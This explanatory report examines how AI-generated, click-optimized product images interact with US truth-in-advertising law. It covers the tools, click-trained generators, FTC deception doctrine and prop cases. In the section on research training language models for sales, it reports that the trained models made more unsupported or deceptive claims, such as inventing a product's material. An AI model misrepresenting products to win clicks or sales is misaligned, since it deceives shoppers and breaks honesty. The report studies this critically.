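# Truth-in-advertising law and AI-generated, engagement-optimized product images

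## What are machine-made product pictures, and who is involved in showing them?

A generated product image is a picture of a product, its setting or its user that an AI model has made or substantially altered. Online sellers use these images in ads and shop listings, and the companies that carry the ads now often supply the software that generates the images. Those companies also run software that compares many versions of an ad and keeps showing the ones that draw the most clicks or sales. Truth-in-advertising law, which forbids sellers to mislead buyers about what they sell, long predates both kinds of software and applies to the results of both.

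Current tools let a seller turn a single product photo into several advertising pictures and test them on real shoppers. For example, a seller might photograph a leather shoulder bag on a white sheet at home and upload the picture to Asset Studio, the workspace for making ads inside Google Ads. According to Google's *About Asset studio*, the software can use one or two product photos to generate scenes with backgrounds, people and situations of use "while preserving product fidelity". Product fidelity is how closely the product in an image matches the one the buyer receives. The seller could create pictures of the bag on a café table, on a wet street and on the shoulder of an AI-generated woman, then have Google show several of them to shoppers to find out which does best.

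### Four things the software can do to a picture

Retouching starts with a photograph of the actual bag and cleans it up. Google's Product Studio, for instance, removes backgrounds and raises image resolution, according to Google's *About Product Studio for Merchant Center*. The outline, colour and stitching still come from the photograph. Raising the resolution is a borderline case because the software has to infer grain and thread the camera didn't record.

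A generated background puts the same bag in a new setting. Amazon gives the example of a toaster moved from a plain white background to a kitchen counter, next to a croissant. It says the click-through rate of such an ad can be up to 40% higher than that of a standard product image. Social Media Today reported that Meta's average increase for campaigns with AI backgrounds is 11%. Both figures come from companies that sell the ads. Even if the bag itself doesn't change, the scene still gives shoppers information about it, especially its size. A small handbag looks like a weekend bag beside an undersized coffee cup. The Straits Times' *Fake AI ads are ruining the online shopping experience* (2026) describes sellers on Shopee and TikTok Shop who came across AI-generated videos of their own products, including calendars shown at wildly wrong sizes.

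Generating the product itself is a bigger step. In the plainest case, the product doesn't exist. Brie Read, who runs the clothing brand Snag Tights, says in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026) that if she asks an AI model for a rainbow handbag and advertises the result, the customer who buys it has been scammed, since the bag "never really existed". More often the bag exists and the software redraws it from a new angle or in a different light. The software has only the front of the bag to work from, so it invents the side view of the clasp and the depth of the base, which may not match the real bag. In ChinaTechNews' *AI Product Images Trigger Consumer Backlash During China's Singles' Day Shopping Festival* (2026), a student in China said a dress she had ordered from glossy AI pictures arrived after a month, wrinkled and with a completely different hemline.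 She said sellers used to edit photos of real goods, whereas AI makes up the details from scratch.

Engineers do try to measure how faithfully a generated picture shows the product. *CommerceGen-Studio* (2026), a technical paper on generating main listing images, scores product fidelity from 0 to 10 on shape, proportions, materials, colours, fine details, packaging text and logos. A change of camera angle alone does not count as an error. But the overall score is a plain average of fidelity, realism, integration, instruction-following and lack of artifacts. A picture with a 5 for fidelity and 10s for the rest would still get 9 out of 10, even though fidelity is the score that matters to a shopper.

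The last operation is generating a person who uses the product. Google's example, quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, combines a photo of a jacket with the prompt "a young man walking in the park" to produce a picture of a model wearing that jacket in a park. TikTok (2025) offers digital avatars that hold a product or try on clothing in a five-second clip. A jacket on a body has folds, a fit and a length that the flat photo does not contain, so the software usually has to redraw the product as well as add the person. *HiFi-Inpaint* (2026), a paper on pictures of people with products, calls preserving product detail faithfully the most critical challenge of the task. In the bag example, the generated woman also sets the scale, so the bag looks large if she is slight.

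### How the seller finds out which picture works

Each version of the ad she compares is a variant, and each showing of it is an impression. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions; Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* gives the example of 5 clicks on 100 impressions, or 5%. A conversion is the step the advertiser ultimately wants, usually a purchase. A variant can get more clicks but fewer conversions. Suppose the plain photo and the café picture each get 10,000 impressions. The plain photo gets 200 clicks and 10 sales, while the café picture gets 260 clicks and 9 sales. Neither count shows how many buyers returned the bag.

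An A/B test makes the comparison under controlled conditions. Google's *About Performance Max optimization experiments* describes one version, in which the advertiser picks a control group of existing pictures and texts and a treatment group of others, decides what share of the traffic each receives, and runs the test, preferably for at least four to six weeks. Google locks these ad materials until the test ends. A seller who notices in the second week that one picture shows the wrong clasp therefore has to end the experiment before she can replace it.

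Since 2026, advertisers have been able to generate and test product pictures in the same tool. PPC Land (2026) described the one-click test that Google announced in May, with a sample experiment called "Lifestyle vs. Solid background images" that split traffic evenly for a month. The treatment had three new pictures and three new headlines. If it won, the advertiser would know that the combination sold better, but not whether the pictures contributed, let alone which detail in them did.

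In an A/B test of this kind, a person still decides what to do with the result. An optimizer is software that takes over some or all of that decision, generating or selecting ad versions to raise a measured result such as clicks or sales. One reason to use an optimizer is that generative models have made candidates plentiful, while shoppers' attention is still scarce. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) points out that every additional candidate uses up traffic, and its method moves traffic away from weak variants while the test is still running.

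Other optimizers use the clicks to change the pictures themselves. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Nankai University and the Chinese retailer JD.com, analysed more than 550,000 ad images, identified 28 visual attributes associated with higher or lower click-through rates, and trained a model to suggest edits based on them. In a one-week trial on a large shopping platform, with about 20 million impressions across 44 product categories, the edited ads had a click-through rate 6.86% higher than the originals, a relative gain that would raise a rate of 5% to about 5.3%. The researchers expect this to bring in about RMB 117 million a year. Before the edited images went live, professionals checked their visual quality and whether product and background suited each other, neither of which requires having seen the product.

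### Who decides, and who sees what

Five parties stand between the bag and its buyer, though one company may fill more than one of the roles.

| Party | Decides | Sees |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | What to sell, which photo to upload, which tools to allow, which result to aim for | The bag, the pictures it previews, the performance figures |
| Agency | The idea, the prompts and the set-up of the test, on the seller's behalf | Pictures and figures, often not the bag |
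| Platform | Which variant each shopper gets, which tools are on by default | All the variants it serves and all the clicks, seldom the bag |
| Maker of the image tool | How the model draws and how hard it tries to preserve the product | At most the uploads and prompts |
| Shopper | Whether to click, buy or send back | One variant, then the bag |

This arrangement is awkward because different parties know the bag and the pictures. The seller can compare a picture with the bag if she looks at the picture, but a seller who has goods shipped straight from a factory may never have held the bag. The platform has all the pictures but nothing to compare them with. The shopper can compare the picture with the bag only after paying.

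Small sellers often do without an agency, while larger brands may hire one. Amazon Ads' *Hisense Mexico and EPA increase return on ad spend by 48%* describes how Hisense Mexico and its agency, EPA, used Amazon's image generator to replace global ads that did not appeal to Mexican buyers. Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok are both platforms and toolmakers. In the JD.com experiment, the two roles were separate, since a Google image model made the edits.

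An incident in June 2026 involved almost every party in the chain. The French cycling brand Van Rysel photographed a model with one of its bicycles and supplied the picture to REI, an American outdoor retailer, which used it in an Instagram ad. A personalization tool belonging to Meta, Instagram's owner, then altered the photo. The bicycle in the ad had a second pair of handlebars coming out of the saddle, a missing crank arm and brakes on the wrong side of the wheel, and the model's face had changed too. According to PPC Land (2026), REI said Meta had enrolled it in the tool automatically. The ad ran for about a week, and it was people on Reddit and Instagram who noticed the errors. The Interline, a fashion-technology publication, thought it very likely that nobody at REI or Van Rysel had seen the image before it went out. That is an inference, but it fits the facts better than the idea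 that a bicycle retailer reviewed the image and approved it.

By contrast, a Meta spokesperson said in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* that the company's terms make it "the advertiser's responsibility to review the AI outputs". In its developer documentation, *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* (2025), Meta also tells advertisers to preview AI-made ads and disclaims any warranty that generated backgrounds or expanded images are accurate. A contract between platform and advertiser may not determine who is responsible to the shopper.

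China Youth Daily surveyed 1,334 people around the Singles' Day sales of November 2026, and 89.0% called AI product displays an upgraded version of misleading shopping photos, ChinaTechNews reported. Clothing, shoes and bags were the worst category, named by 53.8%. The survey recorded respondents' impressions and did not compare any pictures with the goods that arrived.

### Who enforces advertising law

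In the United States, regulators, competitors, consumers and the advertising industry's own review body can all act against a misleading ad. The main federal regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), concentrates on national campaigns, patterns of deception and cases with serious harm to health, safety or finances. State attorneys general and local agencies handle much of the rest. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that covers false advertising, and consumers can bring class actions, according to an outline of advertising law from ANA (2024), the American advertisers' association. Any company or non-governmental organization may also challenge a national ad before the National Advertising Division, the industry's private self-regulatory body, according to BBB National Programs' *File an Advertising Challenge*. The FTC would give low priority to one small seller's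 flattering picture of a bag, but it might give higher priority to the same flaw in thousands of sellers' ads.

The European Union leaves enforcement to its member states. Each must give consumer authorities, courts or both the power to stop unfair practices, and must let organizations and competitors with a legitimate interest start proceedings. Consumers who suffer harm also have remedies. Self-regulators matter in Europe too, most visibly the Advertising Standards Authority in the United Kingdom. Many such bodies draw on the advertising code of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which extends responsibility to "those responsible for preparing algorithms". But the code is voluntary, and a statute may hold fewer people responsible.

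### What is new about it

Flattering product pictures are as old as advertising photography. Retouchers worked on prints by hand, and food stylists still dress dishes for the camera with things no diner would want to eat. Computer rendering came later, and IKEA put its first computer-generated product, a wooden chair called Bertil, into a catalogue in 2006. The Independent's *Three quarters of the Ikea catalogue is CGI* reports that the computer-generated share grew to a quarter by 2012 and three quarters by 2014. According to Slate (2014), the company's first aim was to avoid the cost and trouble of building and shipping furniture for photo shoots. Few customers seem to have known or minded. But IKEA built its images from full-scale scans of the physical products, while the generated bag is based only on a photo or two and whatever the software has learned about bags in general.

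Product pictures have also become cheaper to make. IKEA needed a database of some 25,000 scanned objects, whereas Google gives merchants its Product Studio for free. Sellers can now produce more pictures than any of them would check against the actual product. Asset Studio can edit up to 100 images at once, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has spoken of "like, 4,000 different versions" of a single ad. A 2026 court complaint over scam advertising on Meta, published by the law firm BLB&G (2026), cites those words against him.

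The most important change for the law is that software can select pictures by measuring how people respond to them. An art director who made a bag look bigger than it was knew what he was doing, or could at least be asked about it. An optimizer may arrive at the same picture because more people clicked on it, without anyone intending to make the bag look bigger. This raises the questions of what counts as a deceptive depiction of a product when the picture may be part photograph and part invention, and who is responsible for the picture when software found it and no person chose it.

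## Why would software that maximizes clicks choose a misleading picture?

Software that maximizes clicks can choose a misleading picture because shoppers click before they see the product. They may click on a picture of a handbag because it shows the bag well or because it makes the bag look bigger than it is, and the software counts both clicks the same.

Image generators make errors that can make a product look better or worse than it is. Suppose one draws a bag too large in some variants and too small in others, with no tendency either way. If shoppers like roomy bags, the oversized versions get more clicks, so the optimizer keeps them and drops the undersized ones. The remaining images then exaggerate the bag's size, even though the generator's errors were random. Whether the seller is liable for an error nobody intended is a separate question.

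### Clicks, returns and profit for two pictures of one bag

The picture an optimizer chooses can depend on what it is set to maximize. Suppose a platform shows two pictures of the bag 100,000 times each, one accurate and one that makes the bag look larger. For each picture, 5% of clicks lead to a sale, but buyers who expected a larger bag return it more often. The seller makes $20 on each bag a buyer keeps and loses $15 on each return.

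| | Accurate picture | Picture that makes the bag look larger |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Clicks | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Sales | 100 | 130 |
| Returns | 5 (5%) | 26 (20%) |
| Kept sales | 95 | 104 |
| Profit before ad costs | $1,825 | $1,690 |

The misleading picture gets more clicks and more sales, even after returns are subtracted. It makes $135 less profit, but that result depends on what a return costs the seller. If a return costs less than about $8.57, perhaps because buyers pay the postage, the misleading picture is more profitable too. Even at $15 per return, it is more profitable if its return rate is below about 17%, for instance because some disappointed buyers don't bother to send the bag back. Where the platform charges per click, though, the misleading picture increases the seller's ad bill, and so the platform's revenue, by 30%.

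Clicks also arrive sooner than sales and returns. After about 5,000 impressions each, the misleading picture would have about 130 clicks and the other about 100, a gap just large enough to be statistically significant. By then the misleading picture would have led to six or seven sales and perhaps one return, which might not reach the seller for weeks. An optimizer that shifts traffic toward the leader during the test would already be favouring the misleading picture. Confirming the much smaller difference in sales that aren't returned would take about a million impressions per picture. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to optimize for clicks, even when the seller cares about something else.

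### How engineers train an image generator on clicks

*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the full process of using clicks to train software that makes product pictures. The researchers, many of them at JD.com, keep the seller's photo of the product and generate a new background around it. Clicks train only the language model, which can also read images and writes a description of the background. The image generator Stable Diffusion then generates the background from that description.

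The researchers first pre-trained the language model on 1.2 million examples to give it general knowledge of online shopping. It practiced describing products and backgrounds, writing product titles and drafting prompts for the image generator. It could then propose a sensible setting for a pair of earbuds, but it had no information about which settings attract clicks.

The researchers supplied that information by building a reward model, which predicts which of two pictures will get more clicks. They used its predictions because testing every new picture on shoppers would be slow and expensive. They trained the model on 1.15 million pairs of ads with known click-through rates. Both ads in a pair were for the same product, because people click on water bottles and office chairs at different rates whatever the picture. The model takes in the two pictures and the product's listing details and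 outputs the probability that each picture will get more clicks than the other.

The reward model picked the winner in 58.6% of 1,528 test pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o did little better than guessing. The reward model is therefore unreliable on any one pair, but a slight bias repeated over thousands of pairs can still change what the system produces.

The researchers used these predictions for reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. They ran it on about 32,000 product samples. For each product, the language model writes two background descriptions, the image generator makes an image from each, and the reward model predicts which image will get more clicks. A method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the language model to make the winning description more probable and the losing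 one less probable.

In symbols, let x be the product's photo and listing text, y⁺ the winning description and y⁻ the losing one. Let r(y, x) be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model now is to write y for product x than it was before this stage. Training minimizes

Click loss = −log σ( β [ r(y⁺, x) − r(y⁻, x) ] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly differences in r count. At the start every r is 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour the winner over the loser.

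Used alone, this loss can pull the backgrounds away from the products. The researchers give the example of a sporty scene that suits athletic shoes but turns up behind cosmetics. They therefore added a product-centric step with its own loss:

Product loss = −log σ( β [ r(y⁺, x) − r(y⁺, x′) ] )

Here x′ is a spoiled version of the product data, with 75% of the photo hidden or the text replaced by text from another product. The loss falls when the winning description becomes more probable given the correct product data than given the spoiled version. The full objective is the sum of the two losses.

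Advertising professionals judged whether each product matched its background in pictures of 1,000 products. Before reinforcement learning, 84.2% matched. After five rounds of training on the click loss alone, 59.7% did. With the product-centric step, 79.8% did, so the step prevented most of the decline.

The researchers then tested the pictures for a week on a large shopping platform, with more than 10 million impressions across 44 product categories. Training on the click loss alone raised the click-through rate by 5.7% over the pre-trained model's pictures, and the full method raised it by 7.4%. In a separate A/B test with more than 60 million impressions, adding the new pictures raised the click-through rate by 2%. In the week-long test, professionals made sure that products and backgrounds matched before pictures went live, so the result doesn't show how mismatched pictures would have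 performed.

The product-centric step rewards relevance but not accuracy, because neither loss has a term for how big the bag is or what comes with it. The step also starts from a description chosen for its predicted clicks. Suppose pictures of bags get more clicks with a very small cup beside them, which makes the bag look bigger. The small cup works for bags in particular, so both losses would push the model to keep suggesting it.

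### What other click-based systems reward

Three systems from 2026 use different rewards, but none of them compares the picture with the product that the buyer receives.

*One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts the shoppers who have viewed a product into as many as five groups and generates a separate picture for each group. It uses 20 facts about each shopper, including age, purchasing power, sensitivity to promotions and whether the person tends to buy on impulse. The training reward is the predicted probability that one picture gets more clicks than another within the group. In a week-long test on 10,000 products, the group-specific pictures had a click-through rate of 1.54%, against 1.46% for the same model before click training. Chen and colleagues' method, which targets all shoppers together, reached 1.51%.

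Software that chooses pictures separately for different groups of shoppers could select a misleading picture that it would reject if everyone had to see the same one. In an invented example, half of shoppers check a bag's dimensions. They click on the accurate picture 2.0% of the time and on one that exaggerates the bag's size 1.6% of the time. The other half don't check, and their rates are 2.0% and 2.3%. Across all shoppers, the exaggerated picture averages 1.95%, so the software would choose the accurate one, which averages 2.0%. If it chooses for each group separately, it shows the exaggerated picture to the shoppers who don't check, and those who would have noticed the problem never see it. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether their pictures misled any group.

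The click-trained editing system from Zhang and colleagues can change more than the background. The 28 attributes they linked to clicks include the shooting angle, how much of the frame the product fills, the number of items in the picture and whether the product is in use. Changing the number of items can easily mislead, since a shopper who sees three storage boxes may expect to receive three. The researchers didn't use a reward model in the last stage of training, because earlier ones were right only about 58% of the time. They instead used 68,704 pairs of suggested edits, ranked by the clicks the edited ads got from real shoppers. This makes the measure of clicks more reliable, but it adds no information about the product.

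Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically detectable association between click-through rate and lighting consistency, which covers shadow errors and floating objects. They did find one between click-through rate and harmony between product and background. An AI model assigned these labels, so they may be imprecise, but the results suggest that clicks depend on whether a scene suits the product, and that selecting images for clicks may do little to weed out physically wrong scenes.

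Su, Si and Wang (2026), in *DiffAuction*, consider a different kind of advertising, in which several companies' products appear in one generated image and the companies bid on how prominently each appears. A new image has no click history, so the system estimates its appeal. One AI model describes each product in the image. Another rates the product from 1 to 5 on prominence, brand recognizability, fit with the scene, and how well the scene communicates the product's use or value. With z₁ to z₄ as the ratings, the click-intent score is

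Score = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ − 4) / 16

so four 1s give 0 and four 5s give 1. For each possible division of prominence, the auction multiplies each product's average score by the amount its advertiser bids per unit of click intent. It then picks the division with the highest total, after applying weights and adjustments that the platform has tuned to raise its own revenue.

The score tracks what people say they would click on. Five people who had not seen the rating criteria judged 570 images, and their average ratings correlated with the score at 0.85. However, the study used simulated advertisers' bids and no real clicks.

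The rating for scene fit considers scale, but only whether it is plausible. An AI model can detect from an image that a handbag is taller than the door behind it, but not that a bag that looks 48 cm wide is really 30 cm wide, because handbags come in both sizes. The model in this study also had no product photo for comparison, because the system generates the products from text descriptions. Su and colleagues considered informativeness as a further criterion but ruled it out of scope because it "is not necessarily associated with a higher click-through rate".

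### How a new background can mislead about an unaltered product

Many of these systems try to protect the product itself. Chen and colleagues use a mask, a map of which parts of the picture belong to the product. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step, the software puts the original image data back inside the mask:

Picture = (1 − M) × generated image + M × original photo

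where M is 1 on the product and 0 elsewhere. Other systems rely on instructions. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) optimizes product photos to sway the choices of AI models that can read images. Its prompts allow changes to the context, background, other elements and people, but require the product to stay "exactly unchanged".

Keeping the product unchanged preserves the stitching and the clasp, but shoppers judge size by comparison with nearby objects. Suppose the bag is 30 cm wide and spans 600 pixels, or 20 pixels per centimetre. A cup 8 cm across should then be 160 pixels wide. If the software leaves the bag as it was in the seller's photo but paints the cup 100 pixels wide, a shopper who assumes the cup is a normal size will take the bag to be 48 cm wide. If she scales up the height and depth as well, she will expect the bag to hold about four times as much as it does.

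A background can also suggest a use that the product isn't fit for. A bag standing in the rain looks waterproof, and a bag with a laptop beside it looks big enough to hold it. An added object, such as a matching purse, may look like part of the purchase. The generator can also extend the product past the edge of the mask, for example by painting a second strap that seems to join the real one.

Engineers know about some of these problems. Chen and colleagues' instructions to reviewers listed errors of scale, such as a washing machine next to an oversized bottle of detergent, and unsuitable scenes, such as winter coats on a tropical beach. In *Design Your Ad* (2026), a paper on personalized advertising, reviewers reject pictures if the product is out of proportion to ceilings, tables or baseboards, or if extra objects attached to its edges could cause misunderstanding.

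Such checks work best when everyone knows roughly how big the product is. A reviewer can see that the detergent bottle is too large for the washing machine. To catch the error with the bag and the cup, a reviewer would need the bag's measurements, but Chen and colleagues' reviewers had only the original photo, the title and the new picture. Stricter methods for enforcing product fidelity need to cover the surroundings as well as the product.

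### What happened when researchers trained language models to sell

The most direct experiment on whether training for sales leads to misrepresentation used text. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to turn Amazon product descriptions of electronics into sales pitches. They prompted the models to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

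For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches. Another AI model played twenty different customers, who each chose between them. The researchers trained the first model on the pitch that most of the customers preferred. In a variation, the first model also learned to predict the customers' comments on the pitches.

El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products. They measured how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch, with 50% meaning no improvement. A separate AI model flagged pitches that raised concerns about unfair or deceptive practices, using wording based on United States law. Its verdicts matched human ones on 18 of 20 sample pitches.

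| Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point sales gain had a 5.7% relative rise in misrepresentation, and the version with the 14.0% rise had a sales gain of 5.9 points.

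The absolute changes are small. For Llama, going from 2.28% to 2.60% means about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. The flagging also varied when the researchers repeated it. The untrained and trained Llama models each had a rate of 2.54% in two of their three runs. Qwen's increase was larger in relative terms, but Qwen hardly sold any better after training, so the extra misrepresentation can't have helped much in winning customers.

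The best support for the study's conclusion comes from a repeat experiment whose simulated customers had only demographic traits, such as age, education and income. In that experiment, Llama trained on choices and comments won 57.1% of comparisons, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Across both sets of customers, the average misrepresentation rate rose in all eight sales comparisons. These results make it likely that training for sales can increase misrepresentation even when the model is told to be truthful, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

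In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training on customers' choices, the pitch promised "high-quality materials". After training on customers' comments too, the model wrote that the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, which the product description did not mention. The claim might be true, but the model had no basis for it.

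El and Zou also tested the pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, participants said the trained Llama model's description would make them more likely to buy, so the improvement wasn't limited to simulated customers. But the participants never received a product, so they couldn't discover that a description was wrong. El and Zou suggest that real users might draw on outside knowledge to penalize fabricated claims, which could reduce the problem.

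### What is known about pictures

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment on pictures, which would train an image system on clicks or sales and count the misleading images before and after. The nearest result is from Chen and colleagues, who measured how well products matched their backgrounds. Under the click loss alone, the share of mismatched pictures rose from 15.8% to 40.3%. That is a much bigger change than any in El and Zou's sales results, but it measures something broader. Reviewers could mark a picture as mismatched for its scale, scene or colours, and the paper gives no separate figures for the three. Some mismatches, such as a winter coat shown on a beach, wouldn't deceive anyone about the product.

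Some evidence also suggests that relevance and clicks can go together. Pictures from Chen and colleagues' full method matched their products better and got more clicks than those from click training alone. This result would be less likely if unsuitable backgrounds reliably attracted shoppers. However, the professionals had already screened out visible mismatches, and they would have missed a bag that was too large but looked plausible.

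Research on exaggeration is suggestive at best. *Sense it with your eyes* (2026) examined generated ads designed to evoke physical sensations, such as the coolness of chewing gum. Ads that evoked more intense sensations generally scored higher on an automated measure of persuasion, but some evoked the sensation so strongly that they failed to convey the advertiser's message. The study did not measure clicks, and an intense image of coldness isn't necessarily a false claim about the gum.

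Experiments have shown that training on clicks changes product pictures and can raise click-through rates. The published reward formulas leave out accuracy. We are still inferring that shoppers click more on pictures that overstate a product's size or contents, and that an optimizer will find and keep such pictures. The inference is plausible because flattering errors do occur and the click loss does not penalize them, but how often this happens is unknown.

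Finding out would require data about the products as well as the pictures. Lu and colleagues assembled a dataset of the image preferences of about 610,000 groups of shoppers, drawn from 40 million users. Each entry consists of an advertising image, the product's title, a numerical profile of the group and the group's click-through rate. The dataset doesn't include returns or a separate record of the product's dimensions, so researchers could use it to find the most-clicked picture of a bag but not to check whether that picture was accurate.

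## When is a product picture deceptive under United States law?

A product picture is deceptive under United States law if it is likely to mislead reasonable shoppers about something that matters to their decision, even if every word in the ad is true. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce, and it applies whether the picture was made with a camera or an AI model.

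Congress did not define "deceptive." The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), a letter to a congressional committee, drew a three-part test from decided cases. First, the ad must contain a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the misleading point must be material, meaning it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC still uses the test.

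### How a picture makes a claim

In its policy on food advertising, the FTC explains that it first identifies the claims an ad makes. These include express claims, which state something outright, such as "48 cm wide", and implied claims, which people infer. The picture of the 30 cm handbag beside an undersized coffee cup contains no number, but it implies that the bag is about 48 cm wide. The FTC can often identify an implied claim from the ad alone. When the meaning is less clear, it wants outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand the ad that way.

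Whether a product picture is deceptive depends on its net impression, the message of the ad as a whole. The FTC looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". This matters for generated backgrounds, where a bag and a cup may each be fine but out of proportion to each other.

The FTC doesn't have to show that the picture actually fooled anyone. The false reading also doesn't have to be the only reasonable one. If some shoppers take the cup for an espresso cup and guess the bag's size correctly, but other reasonable shoppers take it for a mug, the seller is liable for the second reading. However, the FTC's letter repeats a 1963 remark that a baker isn't liable if a few people mistakenly believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The agency also doesn't act against most subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, or against exaggeration that ordinary consumers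 don't take seriously.

When a seller aims an ad at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. This could matter when an optimizer shows the image with the enlarged bag only to people who rarely check dimensions, because the seller could hardly argue that careful shoppers would have looked up the measurements. But the FTC's examples are groups such as children and the terminally ill, so applying the principle to an audience that software put together from shopping records would extend it.

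### When a mistake in the picture is material

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it infers that implied claims are material if the seller meant to make them. That inference may not apply when an optimizer produces an implied claim that nobody meant to make. But the FTC also presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics are material, and these probably include a handbag's size but not an invented crease in its lining.

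Where no presumption applies, the FTC may need evidence, such as a reliable survey, credible testimony or proof that people pay more for the feature. A seller's own test results might also serve as evidence. If two variants differed only in how large the bag looked, and the larger-looking one got 30% more clicks, that would be good evidence that apparent size affects what shoppers do. Most tests change several things at once, so they would be weaker evidence.

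### Why correct measurements may not cure the picture

Stating the bag's true width in the listing may not correct a picture that misrepresents it. According to the FTC's letter, reasonable people often don't read a whole ad, so accurate text may not correct a false headline, and fine print may not correct a misleading claim. By the same reasoning, small type under a large picture is a weak remedy. Any qualification has to be legible and understandable.

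A seller who attracts a buyer with a deceptive ad may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A shopper who clicks on the oversized bag and then finds "30 cm" on the product page has already given the seller the click that the ad was meant to win. A generous returns policy may not cure the deception either, because it helps the buyer only after the purchase.

### What evidence a seller needs for a picture

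According to F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, an advertiser must have evidence for an objective claim when it makes the claim. The FTC calls this a reasonable basis. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of checking, and what experts in the field would consider enough.

The same duty covers pictures. *When Is a Product Beauty Shot Too Beautiful*, by the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, advises that a demonstration conveying a specific, objective claim needs evidence. A tape measure is enough to verify the bag's size, but a picture of the bag keeping its contents dry in heavy rain needs a water test, because the generated picture isn't itself evidence. A seller who learns that the bag is waterproof only after advertising it still made the claim without a basis.

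### The sandpaper case and its successors

The leading case on substitutes in advertising pictures is *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965). Colgate-Palmolive wanted to show that its shaving cream, Rapid Shave, could soften even sandpaper. Its agency, Ted Bates, made three one-minute television commercials in which an announcer promised proof, someone applied the cream to what looked like sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved it clean. According to Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion, the "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. A razor could shave real sandpaper of that kind with Rapid Shave, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. Real sandpaper would also have looked like plain coloured paper on television.

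An FTC hearing examiner dismissed the complaint, but the Commission reversed him. An appeals court agreed that the commercials misstated how fast the cream worked, but it twice refused to accept the FTC's order on props. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether Colgate could show the plexiglass without telling viewers, even if Rapid Shave worked exactly as shown and the company had run an honest test to confirm it.

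The Court held that it could not. The commercial led viewers to believe that the cream could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had verified this, and that they were watching the experiment. The last belief was false. Colgate argued that buyers care only whether the product will perform as shown. Warren answered that some buyers want to see proof, and that a seller may not use a falsehood to get around that wish, even if it finds the wish irrational. He compared the plexiglass to a fake testimonial for a good product.

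Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, disagreed on this point. He argued that the law should be concerned with what appears on the screen, and that what happened in the studio doesn't matter if the picture accurately shows what the product does.

Even the majority didn't ban props. The appeals court had seen no difference between the Rapid Shave commercial and one that passed off mashed potatoes as ice cream. Warren replied that the FTC's order did not cover a commercial that merely showed actors happily eating the potatoes. But he said the potatoes would become false proof of the ice cream's rich texture and full colour if the commercial invited viewers to see those qualities for themselves.

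Campbell Soup's case concerned real soup. The vegetables kept sinking to the bottom of the bowl, so the people preparing the shot put clear glass marbles underneath to keep them in view, according to Today I Found Out's *That Time Campbell's Put Marbles in Their Soup* (2019). People judge how much vegetable is in a bowl by what shows at the surface, and the marbles made a modest amount look like plenty. Campbell had an argument of sorts, since a bowl without marbles would have looked like plain broth and undersold the soup. Such tricks were standard in the industry, and Heinz, a competitor, complained to the FTC. A group of law students called Students Opposing Unfair Practices (SOUP) tried to join the case on the public's behalf. Campbell settled in 1970 and agreed to stop.

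Volvo's commercial showed an oversized truck driving over a row of cars and crushing all but the Volvo. The makers of the commercial had reinforced the Volvo and removed roof pillars from the other cars. In Deseret News' *Volvo Admits Staging Advertisements for the Car That You Can Believe In* (1990), a company representative said that the ad dramatized a real event in Vermont in 1988, and that Volvo had only just learned that its agency and the production company had altered the cars. Jim Mattox, the Texas attorney general, said that labelling the ad a dramatization would not have made it lawful in Texas. The FTC penalized Volvo and the agency the next year. TIME (2013) puts the penalty at $150,000 per ad.

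The FTC applied the same reasoning to Nissan in 2014. A commercial had shown a Frontier pickup pushing a dune buggy up a steep sand hill. Eggerton reported in *Nissan Agrees Not To Keep On Truckin* that cables dragged both vehicles up the hill, which was less steep than it looked. According to F&I and Showroom, the settlements still let Nissan and its agency use special effects that don't misrepresent a material quality or feature of the truck.

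### Is a generated picture just another prop?

These cases allow a substitute unless the advertiser presents it as proof or it misstates a material feature. The second exception is fairly simple to apply to generated product images. If the bag in the picture is wider than the real one or has a sturdier clasp, the picture misstates a feature, just as Nissan's hill did.

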